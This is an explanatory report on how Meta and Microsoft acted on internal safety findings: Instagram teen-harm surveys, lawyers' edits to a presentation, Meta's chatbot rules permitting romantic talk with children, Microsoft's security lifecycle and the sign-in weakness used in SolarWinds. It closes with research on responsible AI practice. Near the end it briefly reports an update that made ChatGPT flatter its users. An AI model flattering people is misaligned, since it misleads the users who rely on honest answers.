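Arturo Béjar ran Facebook's safety engineering until 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team after strangers repeatedly made sexual advances to his teenage daughter and her friends on social media.

The team's survey, known as BEEF, asked users what had happened to them on Instagram in the previous seven days. An existing measure counted only experiences that broke Instagram's rules, and the researchers wanted a fuller picture that they could update every half-year, according to slides that later became a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024). The survey ran from 27 June to 8 July 2021, and The Record reported that about 238,000 users took part.

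Béjar gave the results to a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023). The researchers first found that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, then revised this to 13%, which is still about one in eight. *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023) reported that they also revised other figures downwards. It said that more than a fifth of users under 16 had felt worse about themselves after seeing other people's posts, compared with a first figure of 39.4%. Revisions this large mean that the results depended a good deal on how the researchers processed the answers.

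Accounts of the survey still conflict. California Insider reported from a trial that 60% of users had been bullied that week. That figure is probably wrong, because the researchers' first figure for young teenagers was 21.8%, and *Meta Presses Key Witness Over Teen Harm Research*, from Particle.news, gives about one in ten.

Béjar thought the most important result was the gap between what users experienced and what Instagram recorded. Each week, 51% of users had a bad experience, 1% of those users reported it, and Instagram removed the content in 2% of the reported cases. Out of 100,000 users, 51,000 would have a bad experience, 510 would report it, and about 10 would see the content removed. A manager who looked only at reports would have greatly underestimated the problem.

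On 5 October 2021, Béjar emailed the analysis to Zuckerberg and other senior leaders, including Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. He described a "critical gap" between the company's approach to harm and users' experience of it, according to MLex (2026). Sandberg expressed sympathy for his daughter, Mosseri asked for a meeting, and Zuckerberg did not answer.

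Béjar wanted Meta to set goals for reducing these experiences and to give teenagers a simple way to report an unwanted advance. No formal refusal has become public, but he testified that Meta did essentially nothing, and that in September 2023 he still could not find a way for a minor to flag a conversation as an unwanted advance.

Facebook once knew more about helping teenagers than Instagram did in 2019. Before 2015, Béjar's staff at Facebook worked with teenagers to rewrite the questions it asked users who wanted help with bullying. The share of 13- and 14-year-olds who finished the questions rose from 11% to 82%. The staff also learned that in half of the incidents teenagers found most upsetting, the content looked harmless to an outsider, so deleting posts that broke the rules could never solve most of the problem. When Béjar came back, the tools were gone and nobody on the well-being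 team had heard of the work.

### Figures removed from a presentation, 2023

In July 2023 Instagram's designers and colleagues used internal data on who saw which posts to prepare a presentation on teenage safety for Mosseri. Posts about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders had an audience 2.5 times as large among teenagers as among adults, according to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*. Teenagers also saw posts that Instagram considered unsuitable to recommend to them at 1.5 times the adult rate. These ratios don't show how many such posts a typical teenager saw.

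A company lawyer told the staff to remove the figures to "limit" Mosseri's "exposure to this information". Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that he was surprised, because nobody had ever told him to hide data from leaders. According to a staff chat that MLex described, at least six lawyers edited the slides. The lawyers changed a statement that teenagers and parents "are worried about social media" to one that they "care deeply" about it. The states' investigation of Meta was well advanced by then.

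Fogu was still allowed to tell the leaders the figures aloud, and the slides linked to the reports that contained them. He also testified that the presentation was the "catalyst" for Teen Accounts, the separate accounts with stronger protections that Instagram launched in 2024. Mosseri said it was "news to me" that anyone had limited what he saw, and that he wasn't trying to encourage staff to hide anything.

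Fogu still works at Meta and gave the favourable part of this account in answer to Meta's lawyer. Even so, the presentation did lead to a product change, though someone had weakened the presentation first. But the leaders no longer had a written record in front of them. An executive can miss a figure that exists only in a spoken remark or behind a link, and can later truthfully say they missed it.

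### A reminder to take breaks

Instagram's "take a break" feature, introduced in 2021, reminded people to stop scrolling, but only if they switched it on. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on the well-being team, testified that at first 0.165% of teenagers, and later 0.2%, chose a reminder after ten minutes. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that his team argued for switching it on automatically for younger teenagers. Managers refused. Volichenko said that "the tradeoff to core metrics", meaning how long and how often people used Meta's products, "was not desirable."

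The team had measured the feature's failure and proposed a cheap remedy. Managers had this information but rejected the remedy because it might have worked. Béjar testified that performance reviews and pay for staff on such products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). A manager who approved the change might therefore have received a worse review or lower pay.

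Meta made the reminders a default for teenagers after it launched Teen Accounts in 2024. Mosseri objected to the focus on one disappointing feature, saying that Instagram had many other features and had greatly improved this one. His description is fair for 2026, but Volichenko left in 2023, so the improvement came at least a year after his team asked for it.

### How the Oakland trial ended

Most of this testimony comes from a federal trial in Oakland, California, in which four states accused Meta of designing features that addict children and of hiding the harm. The trial opened on 18 August 2026 and ended without a verdict. On 26 August, the day after Mosseri testified, Meta settled with a coalition of more than 50 attorneys general.

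The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced that Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years. About $12 billion is guaranteed. The rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap coming under similar rules, as Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) explained. ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) gave a total of $18 billion, perhaps because it included a separate privacy settlement of more than $460 million. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, although early reports described it as awaiting approval.

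Under the agreement, users under 18 are limited to two hours a day and blocked between midnight and 6am, and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours and stop offering teenagers cosmetic-surgery filters. The agreement includes versions of two changes that Meta's staff had proposed years earlier.

Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement, which New Mexico and Florida did not join. The jury never decided whether Meta's executives had concealed anything, and Zuckerberg, whom the states had planned to question, did not testify in Oakland. In 2026, a Los Angeles court found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who said she became addicted as a child, and awarded her $6 million. A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million the same year, and Meta said it would appeal.

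### Meta's defence

In response to this record, Meta mainly argues that its opponents quote selectively, that the research does not prove Instagram caused the harm, and that the company has launched many safety features.

Lawyers choose the worst sentences from many documents, and a frustrated message in a staff chat may not reflect a company's considered view. Meta could address this problem by publishing more of the surrounding material. Its annotated version of the body-image slides in 2021 added useful context.

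The argument about causes is strong for body image, since unhappy girls may use Instagram more or notice its effects more. It is much weaker for the BEEF survey, which covered events on Instagram itself, such as sexual messages from strangers, whatever else was going on in a teenager's life. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, raised better objections to that survey. He pointed out that the researchers had questioned users worldwide and had not precisely defined an unwanted advance, so some teenagers may have counted things that others would not.

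Child safety experts and some former employees call Meta's safety features little more than window dressing, according to Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The figures for "take a break" support that criticism, but it is less persuasive for Teen Accounts, whose protections apply without any action by the user. Outsiders would need a survey like BEEF from before and after 2024 to settle the question.

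### Did legal risk leave Meta knowing less?

Critics claim that leaks and lawsuits led Meta to restrict its research and so learn less about harm. There is good evidence that it restricted who could read research and how staff could describe it. In a 2021 email, Zuckerberg wrote that recent events had made him consider changing the company's approach to research on social issues. Executives discussed outsourcing sensitive studies or disbanding some teams, but favoured centralising access to the studies, according to Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research*. When Béjar wanted to share his warning with colleagues that autumn, he had to leave out the survey figures and present the problem as hypothetical. The lawyers' edits of 2023 fit this pattern, and Volichenko testified that someone told him his team existed mainly to protect Meta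 in coming lawsuits.

The judge in Oakland also raised concerns about how Meta handled attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. Privilege gives companies a reason to involve lawyers early in sensitive work, although checking claims that a court may later read is also a legitimate part of a lawyer's job.

The evidence that Meta stopped researching harm is thinner. The best example is Project Mercury, a study of people who stopped using Facebook, which could have shown more about cause and effect than a survey can. Plaintiffs say Meta halted it after pilot results showed less depression, anxiety and loneliness among those who paused, according to Particle.news' *Unsealed Filing Alleges Meta Hid Evidence of Youth Harms*. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The project ran in 2019 and 2020, before Haugen's leak, so the leak can't have been why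 Meta stopped it. Béjar also testified that a researcher told him staff could not talk about addiction and had renamed it "problematic use". He came away feeling that addiction was "a topic we were not supposed to research".

In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that four current and former employees had told Congress that Meta's lawyers had interfered with research on children in virtual reality. Meta replied that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022. That count doesn't show whether anyone blocked the most awkward questions. But research on harm evidently continued, and the 2023 presentation depended on it. The claim is therefore mostly right about executives and other teams, who saw less of what researchers knew, but unproven about the researchers.

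The settlement may let outsiders learn more. According to CyberInsider, it creates an independent research foundation, and Meta will give the foundation data from users who consent. An independent auditor will also have access to raw data and internal documents, although the states apparently must keep the audit reports confidential.

### The rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's AI chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child, but not to describe sexual acts to one. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

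Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone said they were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. That is hard to accept as a full explanation, because the document itself set out policy and several departments had approved it. However, some approvers may not have read every example in its 200 pages. Either some of them noticed the passages and let them stand, or the review was too superficial to catch them.

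Messages from New Mexico's lawsuit, which Reuters reported in January 2026, show that safety staff had raised related objections in early 2024. In January, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to romantic chatbot characters that posed as minors for adult users. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed with him. According to notes of a February meeting, Zuckerberg wanted companion chatbots to be less restricted than staff had proposed. In March, an employee wrote that safety staff had pushed hard for a control that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the AI product's managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

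Meta accused New Mexico of choosing documents to mislead. It said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not get explicit chatbots and that adults should not create underage romantic characters. The messages support Meta on both points, though they report Zuckerberg's views secondhand. Meta did not address the parental control, which would have let families decide for themselves while leaving the product available to everyone else.

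Two weeks after the Reuters story on the rules, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and that it would limit which characters teenagers could use. In October 2025 it announced controls that would let parents turn off private chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, though they could still use its general assistant. OpenAI's research had linked heavy use of ChatGPT to emotional dependence even without a romantic character, so a ban on romance would not remove every risk.

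### Automating the risk reviews

While these rules were in force, Meta was also changing how it reviewed new features. NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of risks to privacy and society. Until then, human reviewers generally had to approve a change before release. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision and a list of requirements to meet before launch.

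Meta wanted to simplify decisions and let product teams release features faster. It said it would automate only low-risk decisions, leave new or complicated questions to people, and audit the automated results. But NPR reported that the company was considering automating decisions in areas that included AI safety and risks to young people.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that companies do not judge them mainly on privacy. He agreed that automation could make reviews more efficient but warned that pushing it too far would lower their quality. Another former executive expected that launching products faster and with less scrutiny would create more risk.

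Automation could help with known risks, because software applies the same rule to every launch. If somebody had turned Volichenko's finding into a rule that safety tools for teenagers must be on by default, an automated review could have enforced it. But the review relies on a questionnaire, and a product team can report only the risks it recognises. A human reviewer might ask about something the form leaves out. Automation would not have prevented the chatbot rules either, because people approved them.

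### Points of loss, and what carried over to AI

Meta's executives received Béjar's figures, the proposal to ban cosmetic filters and the request for parental control of chatbots, but each time they gave other considerations more weight. Managers also rejected default reminders because of their effect on usage. Better reports from the researchers would probably not have changed these decisions, except perhaps the one on filters, where Zuckerberg said he wanted stronger evidence.

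Delivery only partly failed in the 2023 presentation, because staff could still report aloud the figures that lawyers had removed from the slides. Facebook also failed to keep its earlier tools for bullied teenagers or the knowledge behind them. It is unclear where the chatbot review failed, because nobody has published what the approvers said about the passages on children.

The most direct similarity between Instagram and the chatbots is who made the decisions. Safety staff could object, but Zuckerberg or the product's managers made the final decision, and both times the company added stronger protections for teenagers after outside pressure had grown. The dispute over defaults also recurred. Instagram's staff had already learned that hardly anyone turns on an optional safety tool, yet Meta first gave teenagers companion chatbots without even an optional switch for their parents.

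Meta had less excuse for uncertainty about its chatbots than about Instagram, where strangers sent the unwanted messages and the company needed a survey to learn how common they were. Meta's own software generated the chatbots' messages, and its staff had written rules for what those messages could contain.

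## Software security at Microsoft, 2002 to 2026

At Meta, staff had to argue for each safeguard separately, and executives could reject any of them. From 2002, Microsoft tried a more systematic approach to software security, building its specialists' knowledge into its engineers' everyday work. Launch reviews for AI models are only a few years old, so Microsoft's experience is the closest long-term record of whether such an effort works and lasts.

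### From a book to a company rule

The effort began partly with *Writing Secure Code*, a book co-written by Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Howard recalls giving a copy to Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, who emailed him the following Monday to say he had read it and loved it. In January 2002 Gates wrote to all staff that when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security".

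Microsoft stopped work on Windows and sent 7,000 programmers to security training, according to USENIX's *Musings* (2020). Lipner and Howard wrote in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005) that these early "security pushes" disrupted product teams' schedules and would have been much harder without active support from top management. Microsoft made the process permanent in July 2004 as the Security Development Lifecycle (Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*). It was mandatory for software that handles personal information, is used by organisations, or connects to a network, but not for a stand-alone game for young children.

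### The steps of the lifecycle

Training came first, because Microsoft could not rely on universities to provide it. Howard complained in *How Do They Do It?* that universities taught students how a firewall works but not how to write software that resists attack. Microsoft's engineers had to take a refresher course every year because attacks kept changing.

When a product team began planning a new version, it asked the central security team for an adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy". The adviser stayed with the team until release, told it which conditions it would have to meet, and warned its managers if the security work was falling behind. This made the managers less likely to get bad news about security in the last week before release.

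During design, the engineers did threat modelling, which means listing how somebody could attack the product. For each component they wrote down what needed protection, how an outsider could reach it, what might go wrong and how likely that was, and then chose a countermeasure. For a program that opens emailed photographs, they might list a deliberately damaged photograph as a way to reach the user's files, and decide to run the photo reader without access to those files. Testers also used the list to decide where to look hardest. The central security team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the process.

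While writing a program, engineers had to run scanners that searched the code for known kinds of mistakes, and they had to fix the security faults that two of these scanners flagged. Testers fed programs corrupted data to see whether the programs failed, a technique called fuzzing. Microsoft also banned a list of old text-handling functions that were easy to misuse and supplied safer replacements. Engineers could follow the ban without knowing how an attacker might exploit the old functions.

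Two to six months before the software was finished, the central security team carried out a Final Security Review. The product team filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview. For major products, testers also tried to break in. The reviewers rechecked bugs the product team had marked "won't fix", in case any were security faults. They wrote up their findings, and the company decided whether to release the product or rework parts of it.

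The review could therefore hold up a release, but Lipner and Howard wrote that it was "not simply a pass/fail exercise", because it was also meant to give senior managers an overall picture of how well the product would withstand attack. If the reviewers found many faults of one kind, the product team was supposed to find out why its earlier work had missed them.

After release, specialists studied each reported fault to determine which test or tool could have caught it and whether the training needed to change. Microsoft used their findings to revise the whole process every January and July, so a lesson could stay in use after the people who had learned it left.

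### Before and after

Microsoft and the trade press compared products by counting the flaws found after release. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gave totals for Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows built with most of the new process. Microsoft later compared Server 2003 with its predecessor over a two-and-a-half-year period. Computerworld's *Microsoft: Vista 'most secure Windows'* reported the company's figures for two PC versions of Windows.

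| Products | Measure | Older | Newer | Fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Security bulletins | 62 | 24 | 61% | eWeek |
| Windows Server 2003 and its predecessor | Vulnerabilities in the first two and a half years | 84 | 49 | 42% | Microsoft |
| Windows XP and Windows Vista | Vulnerabilities in the first year | 129 | 66 | 49% | Computerworld |

The fall from 84 to 49 is probably the most useful figure because it compares periods of equal length and outsiders had the longest time to find flaws.

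None of these comparisons proves that the lifecycle caused the fall. Microsoft did not build the same version of Windows with and without it, and successive versions differed in many other ways. The counts also depend on how hard outsiders look for flaws. Microsoft's bulletins for all its products fell from 72 in 2002 to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004, mostly before the formal process began. The early security pushes may explain some of that decline, but so may other causes.

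Some measures improved partly for administrative reasons. Microsoft released updates on 26 days in Windows XP's first year and on nine in Vista's, but Microsoft's *Windows Vista Security One Year Later* attributes part of the drop to a new monthly schedule. Two outside analysts told Computerworld that Vista had improved on XP, though both questioned the value of counting bugs. One cared more about what attackers were targeting and how difficult the patches were to install.

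There is less independent evidence. Steve Lipner, who helped run the programme, cited fuzzing by the security researcher Dan Kaminsky that had found significantly fewer flaws. The USENIX editorial says of the 2002 effort, "It didn't work", citing the patches that customers still had to install all the time. That is a harsh test for a process whose designers never expected flawless software. Lipner and Howard thought in 2005 that it was too early for conclusive claims. The process very likely removed many faults of kinds that specialists already understood, but nobody can say how many.

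### Andrew Harris and the sign-in weakness

In 2016 Andrew Harris, a Microsoft security specialist who had worked for the US Defense Department, was investigating a break-in at a large technology company. ProPublica published his account in 2024 after interviewing him and several former colleagues.

Harris came to suspect Active Directory Federation Services, a Microsoft product that lets employees sign in once to use nearly all their programs. After months of work, he found that an intruder who had already broken into an organisation's own servers could use the product to pose as the organisation's employees in the cloud, leaving very little trace.

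His supervisor sent him to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws the company needs to fix. Its staff declined to act because an attacker would first have to get into one of the customer's own servers, which they considered the "security boundary". Former employees said the term had no formal definition then. When Microsoft later published one, Harris's finding still fell outside it. The centre had too few staff for the hundreds or thousands of reports it received each month, and one former member said staff learned to look for ways to close a case as "won't fix". In 2023, security staff similarly closed Shane Jones's report about harmful images because it did not fit their definition of a threat.

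Harris then went to the group that managed the sign-in products. He knew that a permanent repair would take time, so he proposed that Microsoft tell customers to turn off single sign-on to the cloud in the meantime. According to Harris, everyone agreed that the problem was huge and nobody agreed to fix it quickly. He recalls a product manager giving him several reasons:

- A public warning would alert attackers to the weakness.
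- Federal employees had to sign in with smart cards, which would no longer get them into cloud services.
- Alienating the government could cost Microsoft a share of a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract for cloud computing.
- Signing in once was an advantage over a competitor, Okta, whose customers had to do it twice.

Harris says the manager called it "a business decision, not a technical one".

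The worry about alerting attackers and the objection about smart cards were reasonable, but Microsoft could have warned its most exposed customers privately. Harris did this himself with the New York Police Department, which turned the feature off, and a senior official there confirmed their meeting. The argument for secrecy became weak in 2017, when the security company CyberArk published the technique with a working demonstration. Harris went back to the response centre, the product group and his superiors, and says none of them changed position. In 2018 he and a colleague realised the technique also got around extra sign-in checks, such as codes sent by text message, but the response centre again declined to act.

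People who had worked at the centre told ProPublica that product managers had little reason to hurry, because their pay depended on releasing new products and features. Nate Warfield, who worked there for four years, said an engineer in the cloud business could win promotion for "the next new shiny thing", but not for fixing security bugs.

### The SolarWinds intrusions

Harris left in August 2020 for CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft. Four months later, news broke that Russian state hackers had breached many companies and government agencies, often by hiding malicious code in updates to network software from SolarWinds, a Texas company.

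The sign-in weakness helped the hackers after they had broken in, by giving them a way from a victim's own servers to its email and files in the cloud. ProPublica reported that they used it to take data from agencies including the National Nuclear Security Administration, and to get into dozens of Treasury Department email accounts. Turning off the feature would not have prevented the break-ins, but it would probably have reduced what the hackers could reach. Soon after the attack, Microsoft advised its customers to turn it off, about three years after Harris had proposed giving that advice.

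Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in 2021 that the hackers had not exploited a vulnerability in any Microsoft product. He also said they had used this technique in only 15%, or nine, of the 60 cases the company had identified by then, though he acknowledged that there were other victims. In written testimony, he said Microsoft's security staff had learned of the technique when CyberArk published it. That statement is hard to reconcile with Harris's account. Harris's former supervisor partly confirmed the account, saying he had referred Harris to the response centre.

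Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings, but replied that its assessment had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". A CyberArk researcher's account provides some support for this. He recalled that when his company described the weakness to a private group of about ten specialists, the others asked what the big deal was. Microsoft's security staff may therefore have made an honest misjudgement that much of their profession shared.

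The evidence about commercial motives is weaker than the evidence that Harris gave a warning. Three colleagues, speaking anonymously, remembered his anger at the product group, but the account of the conversation about the Pentagon contract and Okta comes from his memory alone. The manager and his director did not return ProPublica's calls, and Harris now works for a competitor. Still, his account fits what other former employees said about how Microsoft rewarded its product teams.

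### The review board's findings in 2024

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They had a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable.

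Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage in its cloud services. It had not finished building a system to replace them automatically, and it had no alert for keys that were too old. Other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had automated key replacement where it could when it redesigned its sign-in systems. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed logs that came only with a more expensive licence.

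The Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and in need of an overhaul. It thought any one of the failings might be understandable alone, but that together they came from a culture that gave too little priority to investing in security and managing risk. Microsoft had also published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key, realised soon afterwards that it lacked evidence for this explanation, and waited more than six months to correct the published account.

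The Board compared these failings with the 2002 memo and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". It recommended that the chief executive and directors publish a plan with deadlines and hold senior managers to it. It also suggested that Microsoft consider delaying new features until security had substantially improved.

### Staff reviews, executive pay and the latest results

Microsoft had already announced a Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. In May 2024, after the Board's report, chief executive Satya Nadella told employees to "do security" if they faced a choice between it and another priority. The company promised to put deputy security chiefs in each product group and to tie part of senior executives' pay to progress on security. Smith told a House committee in June that Microsoft accepted responsibility for the problems the Board had found.

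In August 2024 GeekWire published a memo that made security a "core priority" in every Microsoft employee's performance review. In principle, this directly addressed Warfield's complaint. Reviews affect bonuses at Microsoft, but the company did not specify how much the new priority could change pay.

According to Fintool's *Satya Nadella*, financial results determined 70% of Nadella's cash bonus for the 2025 financial year, and security was one of three operational goals that shared the other 30%. His target bonus works out at $7.5 million, so if the three goals counted equally, security was worth about $750,000 of it. His much larger share awards depended on the cloud, consumer and Xbox businesses. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that weaker Xbox revenue reduced his total pay to $90.6 million the following year. The security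 goal probably does more to show staff what the company wants than to change the chief executive's financial interests.

By April 2025, Microsoft had put in work equal to 34,000 engineers for 11 months (*Securing our future*, 2025). Its fourth progress report, *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), listed three objectives as complete, three as nearly complete and twelve as well advanced. *Securing our future* (2026) reported that sign-in checks designed to resist phishing now protected 99.97% of Microsoft's own user-device pairs, and that more than 99% of full-time employees had finished mandatory training. These are the company's own figures, and they mostly measure work done and do not show whether attackers now succeed less often.

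Outside opinion is mixed. Robert Joyce, a member of the review board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort. Thurrott, in *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, thought the company was sincere but noted that, unlike in 2002, it had not halted development of its main products.

Microsoft now also keeps a central register of security risks. Harris said there was no inspector general to turn to. The register could help someone in that position, but only if staff outside a product group can enter a risk and a senior executive has to respond to it.

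### How far the comparison with AI holds

Microsoft could ban a risky text function because specialists agreed that it was risky, a scanner could find it, and a safer function did the same job. Few faults in AI models meet all three conditions.

Harmful answers are also harder to reproduce than security flaws. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 replies, on average. A tester who reads 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful ones, and needs to read about 3,000 to be 95% sure of seeing one. If engineers then halve the rate, the tester needs roughly 47,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

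Repairs also differ between software and models. Engineers can often replace faulty code without changing the rest of a program, but further training can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, as OpenAI found when an update made ChatGPT more flattering.

People also agree less about what counts as harm in AI than in software security, as OpenAI's staff found when they argued over Replika. Microsoft sorts security flaws by severity, and hardly anyone defends a flaw that lets a stranger read private email. But a product manager can reject an AI safety researcher's finding by disputing that there is a fault at all.

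Threat modelling also needs some adaptation for chatbots, because it starts from an attacker. OpenAI's safety tests mostly did the same before the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. A version for chatbots would have to list the ways ordinary use can go wrong as well, which Microsoft's AI red team already looks for.

But the contrast is easy to overstate, because fuzzing also relies on chance and can miss flaws. Harris's finding was much like a disputed AI risk, since specialists disagreed about how serious it was and the quick fix removed something customers liked. CyberArk demonstrated that the attack worked, and Microsoft still did not act. Better measurements would help AI safety researchers, but they would not be enough to persuade a product team that stands to lose a large contract.

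The parts of the lifecycle that seem easiest to copy do not depend on the kind of fault. An AI company can give each product team a safety adviser from the start, have independent staff recheck decisions not to fix a fault, and revise its tests after every incident.

### Known faults and a costly exception

Microsoft was good at putting knowledge about familiar kinds of fault into practice. Specialists turned what they knew into tools, bans and training, which engineers could apply thousands of times without having to argue the case again.

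Acting on Harris's warning required a separate decision, because the only quick fix meant giving up a popular feature. The response centre judged that the weakness fell outside its rules, so it did not turn the finding into a fix. The warning also reached the product group and a vice president. If Harris's account is right, they understood the danger but gave more weight to the feature's commercial value.

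In the case of the old signing key, Microsoft failed to retain safety knowledge it already had. It knew that it should replace such keys, and had done so until the outage in 2021. Its engineers then stopped the routine replacements to keep the service running, and two years later the old key was still valid.

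## What studies of practitioners and of knowledge transfer found

Microsoft's failure to retire its old signing key became public because hackers used the key. Most of the other known failures became public through leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries, so they may be unusual. Researchers can check this with interviews and surveys, which can reach workplaces that never made the news.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of responsible AI work, the industry's name for staff work on fairness, transparency, safety and related concerns in AI products. The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed papers with evidence from people working in industry, and these date from 2019 to August 2025. Five of the nine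 reviewers work at Microsoft Research. All nine had published studies of this kind, so they know the field well, but outsiders might have sorted the findings differently.

### What improved and what did not

Developers have become more aware of fairness and explainability. Before about 2022, many told researchers that these had nothing to do with their work, while people in more recent studies can usually explain why they matter. Most of these comparisons involve different people, so some of the difference could come from who took part. One researcher, Vaast, avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. The interviewees thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

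Companies have also created dedicated jobs, such as responsible AI engineer and policy analyst. In early studies, developers discovered unfair results by chance or discussed them informally in the office. Since 2023, many have described regular in-house tests. Some large companies now have steering committees or oversight boards, but Deng and colleagues found that formal algorithm review boards are still rare and often lack clear authority, money or a fixed place in the development process.

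The low priority of this work has changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 papers, from the earliest to the most recent, report that companies rank it below other AI development, so the well-known cases look typical in this respect. Staff describe small teams that must fit their tests into schedules set by model developers, and leaders who resist when a safeguard costs money or delays a launch. Start-ups have even less capacity for such work because many are struggling to survive.

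More than 120 papers also report that staff lack the knowledge or training to do the work well. Since there are only 161 papers, at least 81 must report both problems. Counting papers therefore can't show whether low priority or lack of knowledge matters more.

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show what people believe is holding them back, but not whether they are right. For example, a specialist whose advice was rejected may blame the product manager's priorities, while the manager may remember the advice as vague. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to change one condition, such as training, and keep the others the same.

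Most of the studies also concern older kinds of AI that predict things such as credit scores. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies whose working practices researchers still need to study. The review is good evidence that these problems are common in the industry, but only indirect evidence about the companies building the most advanced models.

### Does documentation carry knowledge between teams?

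In a field study by Passi and Jackson, which the review covers, staff had not properly recorded how they chose their data features and measures of success, so colleagues struggled to interpret the test results or explain the model's output. Other early studies found that the lack of records frustrated staff and made it harder to pass knowledge between teams.

More companies now document their models with model cards, and some keep internal databases of failures that users report. In a few workplaces, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance goals. But teams follow different standards, nobody may be responsible for keeping a document up to date, and engineers change models faster than writers can revise the documentation.

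It is less clear whether colleagues learn anything from these documents. Deng and colleagues describe more organised record-keeping but cite no measurement of how often a second team read a record and changed a product because of it. Staff in several studies worried that documentation was becoming a formality.

For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation. One data scientist filled in the parts of a template that helped her trace her data sources but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its risk templates after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied. A launch reviewer would have learned little about the product's risks from that team's forms, even though they were complete.

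### Product managers who trust that somebody has checked

Product managers decide what a product team works on and prepare the product for release. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and found that many thought their job was to uphold standards that senior managers had set, whereas engineers and ethics specialists often see product managers as gatekeepers who can stop a harmful feature.

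Some practitioners, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with the risks. One manager described the many teams and approvals a product passes through and said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." If the engineers are relying on him to object, a product can reach customers without anyone having asked whether it is safe. The researchers' survey did not list this assumption among the difficulties, so nobody knows how common it is.

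The survey had 303 respondents in product-related jobs, about half of whom called themselves product managers. The most common difficulty, chosen by 77%, was not knowing what "responsibility" meant in practice. That figure is probably a little too high, because 27% said they had no difficulties and the two figures add up to more than 100%. Respondents also reported lacking resources or tools (46%) and incentives (37%). Nearly half had taken steps to protect private data, but only 25% had audited an AI tool and 14% had taken part in red-teaming or similar tests.

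Smith and colleagues then compared these practices with conditions at the respondents' companies. The odds that a respondent had done red-teaming were 14.44 times as high at companies with a policy on generative AI as at companies without one. The researchers describe this as fourteen times more likely, which overstates the difference because odds are not probabilities. For example, if 5% of people at companies without a policy did red-teaming, odds 14.44 times as high would mean that about 43% did so at companies with one, which is nearly nine times the share.

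In the survey, committed leaders, written principles and policies were each associated with greater use of all eight practices. Clear incentives were associated with greater use of six, but not with protecting private data or documenting how a system works, two tasks that one person can often do without delaying a launch. This suggests that individual managers can take easy precautions on their own but need the company's support for more demanding ones.

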